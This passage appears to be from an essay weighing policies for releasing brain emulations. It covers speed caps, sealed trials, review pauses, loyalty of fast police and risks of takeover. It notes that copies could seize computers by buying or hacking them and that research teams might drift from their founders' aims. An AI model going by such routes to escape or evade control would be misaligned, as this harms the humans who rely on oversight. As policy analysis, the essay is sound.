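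This example assumes that the attacker's members are this selfless, which Hanson doubts for large groups. It also assumes that enough hardware, factories and saved states survive to rebuild the population. A defender who could threaten these resources might still deter an attack. But a government of humans or ordinary emulations could not rely on the fear of mass casualties that has restrained nuclear powers.

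Miller described the race to build emulations as a prisoner's dilemma. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to go slowly and make emulations safe, but each would be better off taking large risks to win, whatever the other did, so both would end up worse off. He hoped the United States would be so far ahead that China wouldn't try to compete, but he doubted humanity would be so lucky.

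Shulman's remedy is to have the joint inspection teams of emulated officials described earlier monitor and test the world's entire population. As more states joined, their combined system could grow into a single world authority, or singleton. Shulman thinks this might be worthwhile because unrestrained competition would push superorganisms into risky changes to their own minds. If a change made workers more productive but also more likely to go insane or lose their values, those who refused it could earn too little to survive.

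Because the inspectors would be emulations, states could not use them to prevent the creation of the first emulations. Until states trusted each other's emulated officials, they would have to rely on human inspectors, who could probably do the job while an emulation still needed a large data centre. A singleton would also be at least as hard to undo as a release. States that joined would hand control to a common authority to avoid losing it to free emulations, so they would need to agree on the authority's constitution before its inspectors started work.

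### Using a lead to prepare

Salamon makes the best case for creating fast emulations despite these dangers. The United States built a nuclear bomb four years before the next country. If a project had a similar lead in emulation, and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than humans, the emulations could do 4,000 subjective years of safety work before a rival caught up.

| Lead over the nearest rival | Subjective time at 5 times human speed | Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed |
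|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5 years | 500 years |
| 1 year | 5 years | 1,000 years |
| 4 years | 20 years | 4,000 years |

Hanson thought the leading project could hardly be more than a year ahead, because information leaks and there aren't many different ways to emulate a brain. A one-year lead would still be valuable at a thousand times human speed, because emulated researchers could do a thousand years of work in that time. At five times human speed, which is about the most that recent estimates allow on present-day chips, they would have only five years.

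*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* argues that emulations could use their extra thinking time quite effectively. It compares emulation to a room in the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z* where two people live through a year while a day passes outside, and argues that most of the room's drawbacks either don't apply to emulations or could be reduced. The conclusion seems right for mathematics, software and the design of institutions, but it is less convincing for research that depends on experiments in the outside world.

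Salamon also points out that emulations would speed up along with their computers. From their point of view, hardware would stop getting faster, so they could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were testing. Developers could also prepare safety measures in advance because they already know a good deal about how humans behave.

This argument assumes that the emulations work inside a closed project, so it supports creating them but not releasing them. Loyalty is again a problem, because a research team that had worked for 4,000 years would be older than most human institutions and might no longer share its founders' aims. To guard against this, the project could pause the team for human review. If it paused the team for a day after each subjective year, a four-year lead would still provide about 1,070 subjective years, and with week-long pauses it would provide nearly 200. These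 reviews would use up most of the lead, but the team would still have much more working time than any rival.

Salamon doesn't consider emulation a safe stopping point. Emulated researchers could build advanced AI faster than humans could, and a group of copies could take over computers by buying or hacking them. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours likewise warns that the world might have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. If advanced AI alone carried a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and emulation first added a 10 per cent risk, the combined risk would be lower only if emulation cut the risk from AI to below about 11 per cent. These invented figures show that emulation would have to make AI much safer to justify the added danger.

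### The risk from partial emulations

Some harm could come before anyone has made an emulation to release. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* argues that a complete human emulation would be very helpful, but that solving only 5 to 95 per cent of the problems involved would be quite bad. Researchers would learn how parts of the brain produce intelligence long before they could reproduce a whole person, and AI developers could use that knowledge to build more powerful systems without human values.

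The post calls these intermediate results partial brain emulations. One might be a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron, which could not think or speak but might reveal how brains learn. Researchers might also use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain, which could produce a system that behaves like a particular person for 30 seconds and then gradually becomes something else. A secret project could in theory hide all these results until it had a complete emulation, but according to the post, that is implausible for such a long and difficult programme.

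Schons says a viable emulation must include the wiring between neurons, some other cells and hormones, accurate neural activity, and the changes this activity causes in the wiring. No existing model has all of these, so every current project is still producing parts. If Schons is right, the first irreversible release could be a published method for making one of those parts. That possibility counts against the open research that Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend.

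The best reply is that emulation research contributes very little to AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on it would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The post that warns of harm also acknowledges that mapping the brain's wiring might do more good than harm, because a map may not reveal how the brain learns. It adds that emulation research would do little further harm if AI developers had already discovered the brain's methods themselves.

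The estimate of one day and the warning could both be right, because the estimate is an average that includes many projects that achieve little, whereas the warning is about projects that make serious progress. A modest brain-mapping programme probably poses little danger, but a huge one that worked out how neurons learn might speed up AI considerably.

### Would emulations arrive in time to matter?

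*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* doubts that emulations could make advanced AI safer. It puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, unless advanced AI arrives first and speeds up the research. By then, much cheaper AI systems could do the same work.

The post estimates the value of spending $100 million on emulation before advanced AI exists. It assumes that emulations would help only during a worldwide halt to AI development, and that the money would make them available about 0.3 months sooner. It then multiplies three rough guesses:

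- a 0.3 per cent chance that the halt would otherwise collapse just before emulations were ready
- a 1 per cent chance that there is such a halt and that emulations are useful during it
- a reduction of 10 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if emulations arrive in time.

0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003

The money would therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe by about three in a million. The post concludes that such an investment is probably not worthwhile, although a much smaller one of $10 million might be. The result depends almost entirely on the estimated 1 per cent chance of a long halt to AI development, so a tenfold higher estimate would make the investment ten times as valuable.

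These doubts concern emulation as a way to make AI safer, and the post explicitly sets aside any longer-term role for emulations. People might want to become emulations for their own sake, perhaps to escape death, and advanced AI could make that possible. Governments would then still have to decide whether to release emulations, with less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours expects researchers to emulate simple animals such as roundworms well before humans, which would give society some warning. If AI did most of the research, that warning could shrink from decades to months.

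The same assessment is more encouraging about the first few emulations. If each needed thousands of chips and ran at no more than five times human speed, a plot that required ten subjective years of thought would take at least two years of clock time. A government could let a handful of these people live fairly freely and still have time to pass a law in response to what they did.

### The emulations' own claim to freedom

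Free release is the only policy that places no special restrictions on emulations who have done nothing wrong. Bradley and Saad argue that a morally acceptable course of AI development must avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. The irreversibility argument deals only with the threat to humanity. If emulations are conscious, keeping them in a sealed territory because of what they might do is preventive detention. A government that took a year to decide whether to release a kilo-em would have confined that person for 1,000 subjective years.

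But emulations could be free even if police could find them and courts could punish them, as human citizens are. They could reasonably demand the same freedom, including the right to choose their work, own property, refuse alteration and leave a bad employer. In the 2008 debate, Hanson said he preferred free emulations who rent or borrow their hardware to enslaved ones. Emulations could have all these rights in a territory that an effective government controlled, and would need fast police and courts to protect those rights.

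Emulations have a much weaker claim to run at a thousand times human speed than to be free from confinement. Nobody can think that fast now, and a slower emulation could live the same number of subjective years over a longer period of clock time. It would lose some opportunities, such as jobs that require fast thinking and the company of faster friends, but it would lose much more by being confined. A speed cap therefore respects emulations' interests better than a sealed territory does.

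The conflict between freedom and safety would also be easier to avoid before anyone made an emulation. A person who doesn't yet exist has no claim to be released, but a government that creates a mind and then decides it is too dangerous to free has wronged somebody. Waiting would still be bad for people who wanted to be emulated, especially those who were dying. They might reasonably accept a slow, supervised life if the alternative was death.

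### Four policies compared

| Policy | What it requires | Main risks | Whether a government could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Secure sites, and agreement among rival states | A rival releases first; the project's owners seize power; conscious minds stay confined | Yes, by releasing later |
| Release under a speed cap | Licensed hardware, and limits on processors and copies | Hidden hardware; copies that escape abroad | Mostly, while emulations need hardware that is easy to find |
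| Release only after tested fast proxies exist | Loyal police and courts as fast as the residents, with divided control over them | The proxies turn against the government, or help it to become a tyranny | Only while the proxies obey |
| Free release | Confidence that emulations will keep laws that protect humans | Humans lose their property or their lives | No, once copies are out of reach |

Not releasing emulations is the easiest policy to reverse but the hardest for one country to maintain alone, since a country that held back could quickly fall behind. It makes most sense while few groups can make emulations and each emulation still needs a large data centre. Free release needs the least preparation, but humans would have to trust laws they could not repair. It would be reasonable only for a government that thought disaster very unlikely.

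The other two policies have complementary weaknesses. A speed cap gives human officials time to respond but does little to stop ordinary crime among the residents. Fast police could stop that crime, but the government needs good evidence that the police will stay loyal.

A sealed trial would have to be very long to show that emulations are unlikely to fail seriously after release. If the trial passes without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as three divided by the length of the trial, by the same statistical rule as for staged bribes. After one successful year, the government could rule out only a rate above three failures a year. To show that the risk was below 1 per cent a year, it would need a 300-year trial without a serious failure. Running both the trial and the released population at a thousand times human speed wouldn't help, because the released emulations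 would have a thousand times as many opportunities to fail each year.

The government could do much better by testing emulations at high speed and releasing them at low speed. Suppose the sealed trial ran at a thousand times human speed, and the government then capped the released population and its police at ten times human speed. Each year of the trial would cover as much subjective time as a century after the release. Three years without a serious failure would show that the risk was below 1 per cent a year.

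This calculation assumes that failures depend only on subjective time and that the two populations are the same size. Life in a sealed trial might also differ from life outside, especially if the residents knew good behaviour would earn their release. The trial could also do serious moral harm, since residents would live through 3,000 years in confinement. The government could use only volunteers and let them leave by moving to slower hardware, though it would then have to count departures when judging whether the trial had succeeded.

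After the release, the government could raise the speed cap in small steps. If the police struggled at 20 times human speed, the government could lower the cap back to ten times while it found out why, as long as it still controlled the machines.
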